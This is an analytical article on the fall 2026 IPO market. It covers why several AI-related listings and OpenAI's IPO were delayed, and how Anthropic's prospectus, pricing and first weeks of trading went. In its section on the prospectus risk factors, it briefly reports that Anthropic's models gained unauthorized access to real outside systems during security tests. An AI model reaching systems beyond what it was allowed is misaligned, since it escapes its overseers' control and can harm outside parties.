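Two of these conditions seem to have reversed in the fall of 2026. Investors wanted higher returns because bond yields had risen, and they had become less confident about profits from AI infrastructure. The model does not depend on panic or mistakes, and it also predicts that companies will return to the market together when conditions improve.

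Craig Dunbar and Stephen Foerster found in *Second Time Lucky?* (2008) that only about 9% of US companies that withdrew an IPO later completed one. Weaker companies are more likely to withdraw, so the delay itself may not have kept most of them from returning. Also, most of the large offerings that slipped in 2026 were postponed rather than formally withdrawn. Still, the figure suggests that owners who expect a second chance are often too optimistic.

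### Did Anthropic crowd the others out?

In October, Wang's sources described a reluctance to compete with Anthropic for investors' money and attention. That reluctance predated CoreWeave's fall. On 2 September a lawyer who works on share sales told ION Analytics that SpaceX and Anthropic might take so much of investors' money that "there may be nothing left". An investor also expected Anthropic to dominate analysts' coverage, and thought companies with an AI story would find it hard to stand out. ION Analytics gave Nscale as an example.

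The worry is understandable given the difference in size. Reuters had reported that Anthropic might raise as much as $100 billion, and Oura, Nscale, SB Energy and AirTrunk together sought about an eighth of that. A fund planning a large order for Anthropic would have to keep cash ready or sell other shares, and its technology analysts would be busy with Anthropic's very long prospectus.

If crowding out was important, large offerings and AI offerings should have suffered most, and small specialized ones should have gone ahead. This is roughly what happened. Seven of the nine companies that went public in October were in or close to biopharma, according to Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. But doubts about AI spending would have produced a similar pattern, so the pattern doesn't show whether crowding out was important.

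Other evidence suggests that investors were not short of money. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Meta announced a sale of $38 billion in common and preferred shares, more than it had first planned, and its stock fell less than 2%. Investors evidently had plenty of money for a company they knew. AirTrunk was selling a property trust in Singapore, but that sale appealed mostly to investors who want rental income, and they are unlikely to have been setting money aside for Anthropic.

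Companies may also have delayed their listings to see how Anthropic's went. Its IPO would show what investors were prepared to pay for a major AI company, and Chittum quotes Kennedy as saying that a success would be "a huge win for the rest of the market". A company that could wait a few weeks would have this information before it listed. From the outside, such a delay looks the same as one caused by fear of competition, but it has the opposite implication for what happens afterwards, because a company waiting for this information would hurry to list if Anthropic did well.

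Anthropic's timing made the problem worse for either kind of company. In early September the market expected it to list before the midterms, but by October reports pointed to mid-November. That left companies that wanted to list after Anthropic with only a few weeks in December, and Kennedy thought a further delay would leave them even less time.

Anthropic's listing therefore probably helped empty the calendar, mainly by discouraging other companies from listing in November. It does less to explain the delays of September and early October. Without Anthropic, Nscale would still have had to answer the SEC, and SB Energy would still have lacked buyers at $50 billion. The companies that Anthropic did deter may never have appeared on anyone's list, because they had filed confidentially or had not yet filed.

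## Why did OpenAI put off its listing until 2027?

OpenAI could have been a second giant listing in the fall of 2026, but by late June it was leaning toward 2027. That was about three months before Oura, SB Energy and Nscale missed their planned dates. OpenAI had filed only confidentially and never published a prospectus or a price range, so it does not belong with the companies that dropped out in September and October.

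### Early doubts about the finances

The first reported doubts about a 2026 listing came from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. In April, The Information reported that she thought the company was not ready to go public that year, according to Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*. She saw risks in its spending commitments and was not sure revenue would grow fast enough to support them. She had apparently clashed with chief executive Sam Altman over the timing.

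OpenAI could afford to wait. In March, investors had committed $122 billion in a private round that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). On 8 June, OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidentially for an IPO but said it had not decided on the timing.

On 25 June The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. Its advisers had pointed to its finances and to the volatile shares of the newly listed SpaceX, and Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, about 17% above its March valuation. Bloomberg published a similar report the next day. CNBC added that OpenAI had not set a date or held pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

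At a staff meeting on 19 August, Friar likewise said OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue and made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses had widened.

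### Altman's safety explanation

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry over safety concerns. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Calls to slow AI development followed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded publicly.

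On 11 September, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked whether the IPO would come in 2026 or 2027, he answered "not 2026". According to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026), this was the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year. Altman said the company had a lot to do on safety and on working out how the industry and governments could cooperate.

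Safety cannot explain why OpenAI initially preferred 2027, because it already had that preference at least eleven weeks before Coxon resigned. But in August Friar had left open a listing before 2027, and safety may explain why Altman ruled it out three weeks later. A 2026 listing was still feasible then, since Anthropic did not publish its own prospectus until late October.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to avoid publishing a prospectus that fall. In September it told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds actual sales when a company is growing. OpenAI's revenue for the whole third quarter was about $10 billion, or $40 billion at a yearly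 rate. The $50 billion figure is plausible for a fast-growing company, but the earlier one would have been hard to defend in a prospectus.

In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) called the safety fears "deeply valid" but wondered whether an apocalyptic future was easier to talk about than present concerns.

In November Altman made a broader argument that does not depend on Coxon. At an event held by the news site Semafor, he said there were "real downsides to being public" and mentioned a volatile period for the industry and big decisions on safety. A listed company that holds back a profitable model has to justify the lost revenue to its shareholders, and some of them may sell. But this argument also applies to 2027, unless OpenAI expects to have made the hardest decisions by then.

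### The private funding round

OpenAI looked for more private money instead of listing. The Financial Times reported on 15 September that large investors had started early talks with the company about a funding round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. The next day The New York Times reported that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing demand for its coding tool Codex and its latest models. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the money could let the company delay its listing by one or two quarters (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

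The terms then got steadily worse for OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Amount sought | Valuation | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 September | Not set | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted | None |
| 30 September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | None reported |
| 22–23 October | $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | None reported |
| 31 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | None reported |
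| 6 November | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion |

Bloomberg reported the $30 billion target, according to a summary by Rao (2026), *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*. OpenAI lowered the valuation by $150 billion around 23 October, according to Ishtiaque (2026), *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss*. A week later it also lowered its fundraising target because some investors had cut their commitments during the sell-off in AI shares, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. The first $11 billion arrived in early November, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

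Accounts differ on why OpenAI wanted the money. *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the round as a bridge, meaning money to last until the IPO. Friar called it unplanned and opportunistic. She said in November that investors had contacted OpenAI after a well-known publication wrongly reported that it was raising money. Her account agrees with the Financial Times on one point, that investors made the first approach. It fits the later months less well, because a company merely taking advantage of spare demand has little reason to cut its price and keep the round open.

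Most of the December news about the round comes from one Financial Times article, published on 1 December, for which the newspaper spoke to six people familiar with the fundraising. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the article in detail. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and had secured only about $11 billion. A financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The expected participants included SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

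The same article reported that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Only the half-year was new, since Altman had ruled out 2026 in September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said on 4 November that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Several outlets still presented the plan as a new delay, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) describes it as a shift from an earlier expectation of a 2026 listing. Because OpenAI will need audited results for 2026, a listing between March and June seems most likely.

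### Which explanation fits the dates?

Concern about OpenAI's finances is the oldest and most often repeated of the reported explanations. Friar's doubts date from April, OpenAI's advisers raised the finances again in June, and later figures supported their concern. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, or 3 cents for every dollar of revenue. Radar Digital notes that the comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's figure comes from its prospectus and OpenAI's from reporters' sources.

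Altman's reported price target also predates the fall, but it doesn't fully explain the delay. In September private investors were offering a $1.2 trillion valuation, more than the $1 trillion he had reportedly wanted in June. OpenAI was by then asking for $1.5 trillion, and it still ruled out listing that year. Altman may have raised his target as the offers rose, or he may have doubted that public investors, who would see OpenAI's full accounts, would pay as much as private ones.

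Market conditions partly explain the delay. SpaceX's volatile shares were among the advisers' reasons for waiting in June, and CNBC reported in August that OpenAI's investors were still watching those shares' uneven trading. But the sell-off in AI shares came in October, after Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing. It helps explain why the private round shrank, and it would have made it hard for OpenAI to reverse that decision.

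The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI preferred 2027 because its finances were weak and it hoped for a higher price, and that the safety alarm gave Altman an occasion, and possibly another reason, to state that preference publicly.

### The case for going second

After Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Reuters that the company had "volunteered to absorb all the disclosure risk first", as quoted in TechFinitive's *Anthropic's IPO is a milestone for AI*. He said this gave OpenAI "a free option" to watch how institutional investors reacted to a leading AI developer's audited accounts before setting its own price.

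Nobody had seen accounts like Anthropic's before, so investors might have focused on an alarming number, such as spending on computing power. By waiting, OpenAI could learn from their questions which parts of its own accounts needed the most explanation. If Anthropic's sale failed, OpenAI could stay private and avoid the embarrassment of a failed offering.

Waiting also lets OpenAI show investors a larger business. It has told them to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 36 times the 2026 revenue but only 12 times the 2027 forecast. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. But *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) cites reports that sales growth has since stalled. If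 those reports are right, each month of waiting raises the valuation less than OpenAI hoped.

Altman and Friar both said on 16 November that they were not worried about Anthropic listing first. Friar thought Anthropic's IPO was good for the industry and for OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*). The interviewer had asked Altman whether OpenAI might end up like Lyft, the ride-hailing company that fell far behind Uber. Lyft went public before Uber, in 2019, so the example is not evidence that listing first helps. According to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026), the Financial Times made the same comparison in December to describe the risk of being permanently second, but wrote that it was too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

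### What waiting has cost

Rolfes's option had a cost, and other investors bore some of it immediately. In June, reports of the delay sent SoftBank's shares down by as much as 13%. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI stock by October, and its shareholders had bet on an early listing. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped.

The main cost of the delay to OpenAI is cash. The Information reported that the company could use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At those rates, the $11 billion it had raised by December would last about three months and the full $20 billion five or six, which matches the delay of one or two quarters that Bloomberg's source mentioned. The $122 billion that investors committed in March would cover more than two years, so OpenAI is not about to run out of money, though investors often pay such commitments in stages.

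Investors also used Anthropic's accounts to judge OpenAI. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion many had expected, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At the same ratio of value to revenue, OpenAI, with $10 billion in revenue, would be worth about $880 billion, close to its valuation in March and 29% below what it was asking. That estimate includes no discount for OpenAI's much larger losses. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

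But the benchmark can change quickly. Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week to 1 December, from close to the offer price. The same calculation would then have valued OpenAI at nearly $1.2 trillion. If the rise lasted until the spring, waiting would look much wiser.

The private round has made it harder for OpenAI to accept a moderate price. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that the company is in a "down-round trap" because it would probably have to list below its private valuation, which would raise less cash and damage its reputation for growth. Two investors told the Financial Times that a listing below $1.25 trillion might be necessary unless the mood toward AI improved. A listing at $1 trillion would have met Altman's reported target in June, but it would mean a 20% loss for anyone who bought shares at $1.25 trillion in the fall.

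## Why did Anthropic go ahead when others waited?

Anthropic delayed its listing too. When it filed confidentially on 1 June, it had just raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Fortune (2026) wrote that it might go public as soon as the fall, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said mid-August was possible if Anthropic moved as fast as SpaceX had. By September many investors expected an October listing. Then The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was aiming for November, according to a 19 September article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026).

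Some of Anthropic's advisers thought a November sale would let it present third-quarter results as evidence of its competitive position. The Journal's sources said Anthropic had settled on November before Jacob Coxon's public warning, so the safety alarm Altman cited does not explain this delay. Bloomberg reported on 1 October that the roadshow would start in the week of 9 November and that Anthropic was determined to list before the end of the year (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*).

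SB Energy and Nscale had published their prospectuses but did not start their roadshows when the rules allowed. Anthropic changed its plans before it published anything, and after 26 October it kept to its timetable. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Journal gave the week of 16 November as the listing target, and trading began on the 19th. Anthropic's delay also gave investors another quarter of accounts to examine. The people who explained the delay were close to the sale and had reason to present it favorably, but the company did publish the extra figures.

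### The figures in the prospectus

Journalists had already seen much of the prospectus. Reuters obtained a draft in late September, and the Journal reviewed one in October. The public version confirmed their figures of $16.3 billion in revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. But its accounts stopped at 30 June, and it left the total for computing contracts blank. Anthropic filled both gaps in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment in detail.

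The amendment corrected several numbers that investors had been using. The second-quarter forecasts in the table below come from Wang's Reuters report of 14 August, *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. The leaked third-quarter revenue comes from Zhang's (张) *同行IPO集体退潮，Anthropic独闯11月中旬窗口*, the leaked margin from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and the earlier total for computing from Wheatley.

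| | Forecast or leaked | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | At least $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Second-quarter operating profit | $559 million | $974 million |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Third-quarter growth | About 45% | 47% |
| Third-quarter adjusted operating margin | 11% | 15% |
| Computing and infrastructure commitments | $518 billion | $895.4 billion |

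The business was thus slightly better than the leaks had suggested, and its obligations were much larger. The commitment figures differ partly because they come from different dates, and Anthropic kept signing contracts in between. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October prospectus and the amendment.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was slightly higher than in all of 2025. It then grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Growth also slowed in dollars, with quarterly revenue rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4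 billion in the third, so the slowdown wasn't just the result of a larger base.

Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half, almost four times as much as a year earlier and 55% of revenue, according to figures in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

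### How the notes produced a $72 billion loss

The net loss of $80.7 billion was one of the largest half-year losses any company had ever recorded, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). About $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so it becomes more valuable when the shares do. A company that carries its notes at their current value has to record that increase as a loss.

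Suppose a lender pays $100 million for a note that converts into 10 million shares, or $10 a share. A year later the shares are worth $25 each. The note is now worth $250 million, so the company reports $150 million more debt and a $150 million loss, although it has paid out no cash. When the lender converts, the company issues 10 million new shares and removes the debt from its accounts.

The other shareholders do bear a cost, because the lender gets shares worth $25 for $10 each and the other shareholders' stake in the company shrinks. A buyer in the IPO can allow for this by including the new shares when valuing the company. Subtracting the accounting loss as well would count the same cost twice. Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's notes as already converted in practice.

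Franzen found another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments in the cash-flow statement. Together with the $72.4 billion, these charges slightly exceed the net loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months, though partly because of the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. The $42 billion net loss for 2025 also included a $34 billion accounting charge, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Anthropic's reported losses grew as investors valued the company more highly.

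### $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion?

In August, shareholders were talking about a valuation of $2 trillion. Wang reported that bankers and investors were basing their estimates on Anthropic's 2028 revenue, which the company expected to be between $190 billion and $200 billion. Investors usually value an established company on its profits, but Anthropic had only just become profitable. They often use revenue instead for young software companies, though they seldom look two years ahead. The backers of Cerebras Systems, which listed earlier in 2026, had also cited revenue expected in 2028.

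Investors compared Anthropic with the software company Palantir, the cloud infrastructure company Cloudflare, and SpaceX. In August, Palantir was worth 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and Cloudflare and SpaceX 41.6 times. Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $50.2 billion if the fourth quarter only matched the third, and at 41.6 times revenue the company would be worth about $2.1 trillion. The higher valuation was therefore in line with these companies, but all three had very expensive shares, and investors were becoming less willing to pay such prices as interest rates rose.

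| Revenue used | Amount | Multiple at $1.5 trillion | Multiple at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 326 | 435 |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third | $50.2 billion | 30 | 40 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | 22 | 29 |
| Company forecast for 2028 | $190–200 billion | 7.5–7.9 | 10–10.5 |

These multiples divide market value by revenue without subtracting Anthropic's cash, which would lower them by less than a tenth. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* also puts a $2 trillion valuation at 10 times 2028 revenue, but at only 200 times 2025 revenue, because it uses $10 billion as revenue for that year. That figure may mistakenly reflect the annualized rate, which had reached about $9 billion by December 2025, rather than revenue for the full year.

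The 2028 forecast requires less growth than its size suggests. If revenue grew 15% a quarter from its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach about $196 billion in 2028. A 15% rate is less than a third of what Anthropic had just reported, but the company would have to sustain it for nine quarters. At 10% a quarter, 2028 revenue would be about $139 billion. An investor willing to pay ten times 2028 revenue would value the company at about $2 trillion with 15% growth and $1.4 trillion with 10%, so a fairly small disagreement about growth can account for the whole dispute.

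Kitson (2026), in the AFP report *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, writes that expectations fell to $1.5 trillion because of the slowdown in the third quarter. But there were already doubts about $2 trillion. In August the investor David Merkel told Wang that Anthropic might get $2 trillion but that he wondered whether it would stay there. On 2 October, before the third-quarter figures leaked, Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever*, described persistent questions about Anthropic's growth and its chances of reaching $2 trillion.

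Existing shareholders were more optimistic. In September they expected Anthropic's annualized revenue to exceed $110 billion by the end of the year, and some investors predicted a market value of up to $2.4 trillion once trading began. Both existing shareholders and prospective buyers had a financial interest in the price.

### Cheaper rivals and fixed costs

Anthropic can meet its forecast only if customers keep paying extra for Claude. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average only about four months behind closed ones, according to the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Kitson. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds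 of the money spent there, presumably because developers gave routine work to cheaper models and paid for Claude when quality mattered more.

Prices were also falling quickly. The investment research company Morningstar calculated that processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026, a drop of 97%. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, offsetting roughly a tenth of the gain from higher usage. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argued that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. An individual company could still lose revenue, however, because its customers can move to a competitor.

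Some customers also worried about their bills. Axios reported in June that companies were looking at cheaper models or choosing more carefully which tasks to give to AI. ION Analytics argued that a human could still prepare a bank's pitch deck more cheaply than an AI agent, since somebody has to check the agent's work for errors. The prospectus contains strong evidence on the other side, a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. But a year-long comparison would barely reflect any cuts that customers had started making over the summer.

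These doubts matter more because Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its revenue. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half, and many customers had made no long-term commitment. Yet Anthropic may have to pay for computing capacity for years, even if it does not use it. One equipment lease will cost it about $125.2 billion over five years. Its total commitments of $895.4 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of this spending is avoidable. Using the October prospectus, AFP counted at least $417 billion in firm commitments since late 2025 and wrote that cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double the total. The research firm New Constructs called the listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility."

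### Safety as a financial risk

Risk factors take up about 94 pages of the prospectus. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, and that some of its contracts with outside evaluators do not cap its liability for certain claims. It also warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

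Anthropic acknowledged that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. In the November amendment, it added that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo notes that reaching this threshold could trigger extra safety rules.

When Anthropic prepared to meet potential investors in September, some of them planned to ask how slower model releases would affect its finances. Its advisers and existing shareholders expected little effect, because current models would keep earning money. But more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers might have been content with older models if nothing better had been available, but if Anthropic alone paused, competitors could still offer better ones.

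Mowshowitz criticizes the prospectus for the opposite reason. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would look like a normal company.

### Reasons not to wait

Dotan and colleagues argued that AI developers need so much capital that they eventually have to go public, even in a bad market. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it could probably have waited a year. Its commitments, however, average about $45 billion a year over two decades. If growth disappointed, Anthropic would need new money just when investors were least willing to provide it, and raising money early guarded against that.

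Anthropic also offered investors a rare chance to own a leading AI developer that earned nearly all of its revenue from AI. They could instead buy SpaceX, which owns xAI, or Google, but they would also be buying a rocket business or an advertising business. According to Zhang, many large investors were optimistic about Anthropic for this reason despite the sell-off in AI infrastructure.

This advantage would not last. In June, Axios assumed that OpenAI would publish its own prospectus before Anthropic set a price, so OpenAI's decision to wait left Anthropic with less competition than expected. Some of Anthropic's shareholders still worried in September that a huge private funding round for OpenAI would draw money away from the IPO.

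Even a short delay could therefore have hurt the sale. After Thanksgiving, Anthropic would have had to sell a record amount of stock in December, when trading is thin. If it missed December too, it might have had to wait for audited 2026 accounts and sell in the spring, when OpenAI might also be listing.

Going public also threatened the founders' control less than it would at most companies. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, one special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. If the founders hold back a profitable model for safety reasons, the kind of conflict Altman worried about, public shareholders can't outvote them. But shareholders can still sell, and a low share price would make it harder to raise money and keep employees.

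Anthropic's biggest advantage over the companies that waited was probably that it could afford to lower its price. OpenAI risked listing below its private valuation, while Anthropic could accept a quarter less than $2 trillion and still be worth 55% more than in its last private round. The offering also covered only about 5% of the company's stock. According to Anthropic, it consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, including about 24 million sold by existing shareholders. If the company was worth $2 trillion, buyers paid about $27 billion less than their shares were worth, which is only 1.4% of the company's value.

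## How did Anthropic's sale go, and did other companies follow?

The 15 days between Anthropic's prospectus and its roadshow included the midterm elections and the worst day for technology shares in a year. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which tracks nearly all the shares on Anthropic's chosen exchange, fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) cites doubts about AI's financing and returns, and fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction.

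Anthropic kept to its timetable. Two days before the fall, it had announced that the investment platform RetailBook would offer Anthropic shares to individuals in the UK, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. On 10 November it opened its roadshow, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

### A higher price for more shares

The top of that range valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, 30% less than the $2 trillion that shareholders had discussed in August. This "fully diluted" valuation includes shares the company may have to issue later, such as those for employees with stock options. Banks often start with a cautious range because a price increase attracts buyers, while a cut scares them off.

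Recent buyers of new shares also had reason to be cautious. By 16 November, shares from the ten largest US IPOs of 2026 had fallen an average of 20.5% from their offer prices, according to *Börsnoteringarna har slutat i fiasko* (Stenlund, 2026). Bloomberg's October figure of a 2% average gain covered all the year's US IPOs and predated the November sell-off.

The roadshow took place in a nervous market. Nvidia, which was about to buy roughly $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November, and the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies fell 2.7% in the week before pricing. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026) quotes Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, who doubted that anyone looks back and wishes a company had listed a week earlier.

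Bankers told investors that orders had reached nearly seven times the shares on offer. Those orders would be worth about $450 billion at the top of the price range, but Oura's postponed sale had shown that a company with a full order book may still not get the price it wants.

Anthropic's final terms are better evidence of demand. On 18 November it set the price at $83, above the range, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. It also increased the offer to 980 million shares. A company that sells more shares normally expects a lower price, so buyers must have wanted considerably more stock than Anthropic originally offered.

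| | Shares | Price | Money raised | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 825 million | $70 | $57.8 billion | about $1.3 trillion |
| Top of the range | 825 million | $78 | $64.4 billion | about $1.4 trillion |
| Final terms | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion |

A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18.1 billion shares. The 980 million shares in the public offer were therefore about 5.4% of the company.

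### The private sale alongside

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock to selected investors, including Nvidia, in a private placement outside the public offer. They paid the same $83 a share (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut*), so they received about 313 million shares, or 1.7% of the company.

Reports differ on the size of the IPO partly because some include this $26 billion placement. Just before pricing, The Business Times published a total of $90.4 billion, which combines the placement with $64.4 billion from the public offer at $78. On the original terms, the public offer alone would not have beaten SpaceX's record of $75 billion, but the final public offer did.

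Kitson adds the placement to the final offer for a total of $107.3 billion raised. Anthropic received about $105.3 billion of that before fees. The other roughly $2 billion went to existing shareholders, who sold about 24 million of the public shares.

The placement is weaker evidence of demand than the public offer. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and benefits if they grow, so it may accept a price that an ordinary fund would not.

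### Two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, their highest price that day, and closed at $97.17. The close was 17% above the offer price, even though the Nasdaq Composite fell to a seven-month low the same day. The values in this table are based on 18.1 billion shares.

| Date | Share price | Compared with $83 | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | $2.0 trillion |
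| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.76 trillion |
| 19 November, after hours | $91.05 | +10% | $1.65 trillion |
| By 26 November | Below $83 | Negative | Below $1.5 trillion |
| Highest price by 4 December | $123.20 | +48% | $2.2 trillion |
| 4 December | About $120 | About +45% | About $2.2 trillion |

Kitson gives the value of $1.76 trillion for the after-hours price, but it matches the close.

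The shares fell further the next morning, dropping 10% before the market opened, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic shares fall as fears over AI boom dominate* (2026). *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that they had fallen below the offer price by Thanksgiving, 26 November. Some critics called the IPO a bust, and at least one compared it to a "rug pull", a fraud in which a cryptocurrency's promoters disappear with buyers' money.

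The shares recovered just as fast. By 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Terrats, writing the same day, describes a rebound of "more than 40%", but measures it from the low rather than from the $83 offer price. The figures are compatible because the low was only slightly below the offer price. Terrats links to a Motley Fool article of 27 November about a 28% fall, which would mean a price of about $80 if measured from the first trade.

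The Nasdaq Composite was at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026), slightly lower than after the plunge of 5 November, so a general recovery does not explain the rebound. The small float probably made the price swing more in both directions.

The banks' over-allotment option may have softened the fall by giving them a reason to buy shares on the exchange below $83. If they instead used the option in full, Anthropic would receive another $12.2 billion.

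Individual investors' returns depended on how they had bought. Those who received shares at the offer price, up to 196 million shares, were about 45% ahead on 4 December. Those who bought at the first trade were down 13% by that evening and more than 25% at the low, but were about 8% ahead on 4 December.

Terrats thinks such short periods are the wrong way to judge the investment. He runs a company that builds software on Claude, so he is not neutral, but he also gives the skeptics some support by reporting that 11 of the 15 largest US IPOs since 2006 were below their offer price after a year.

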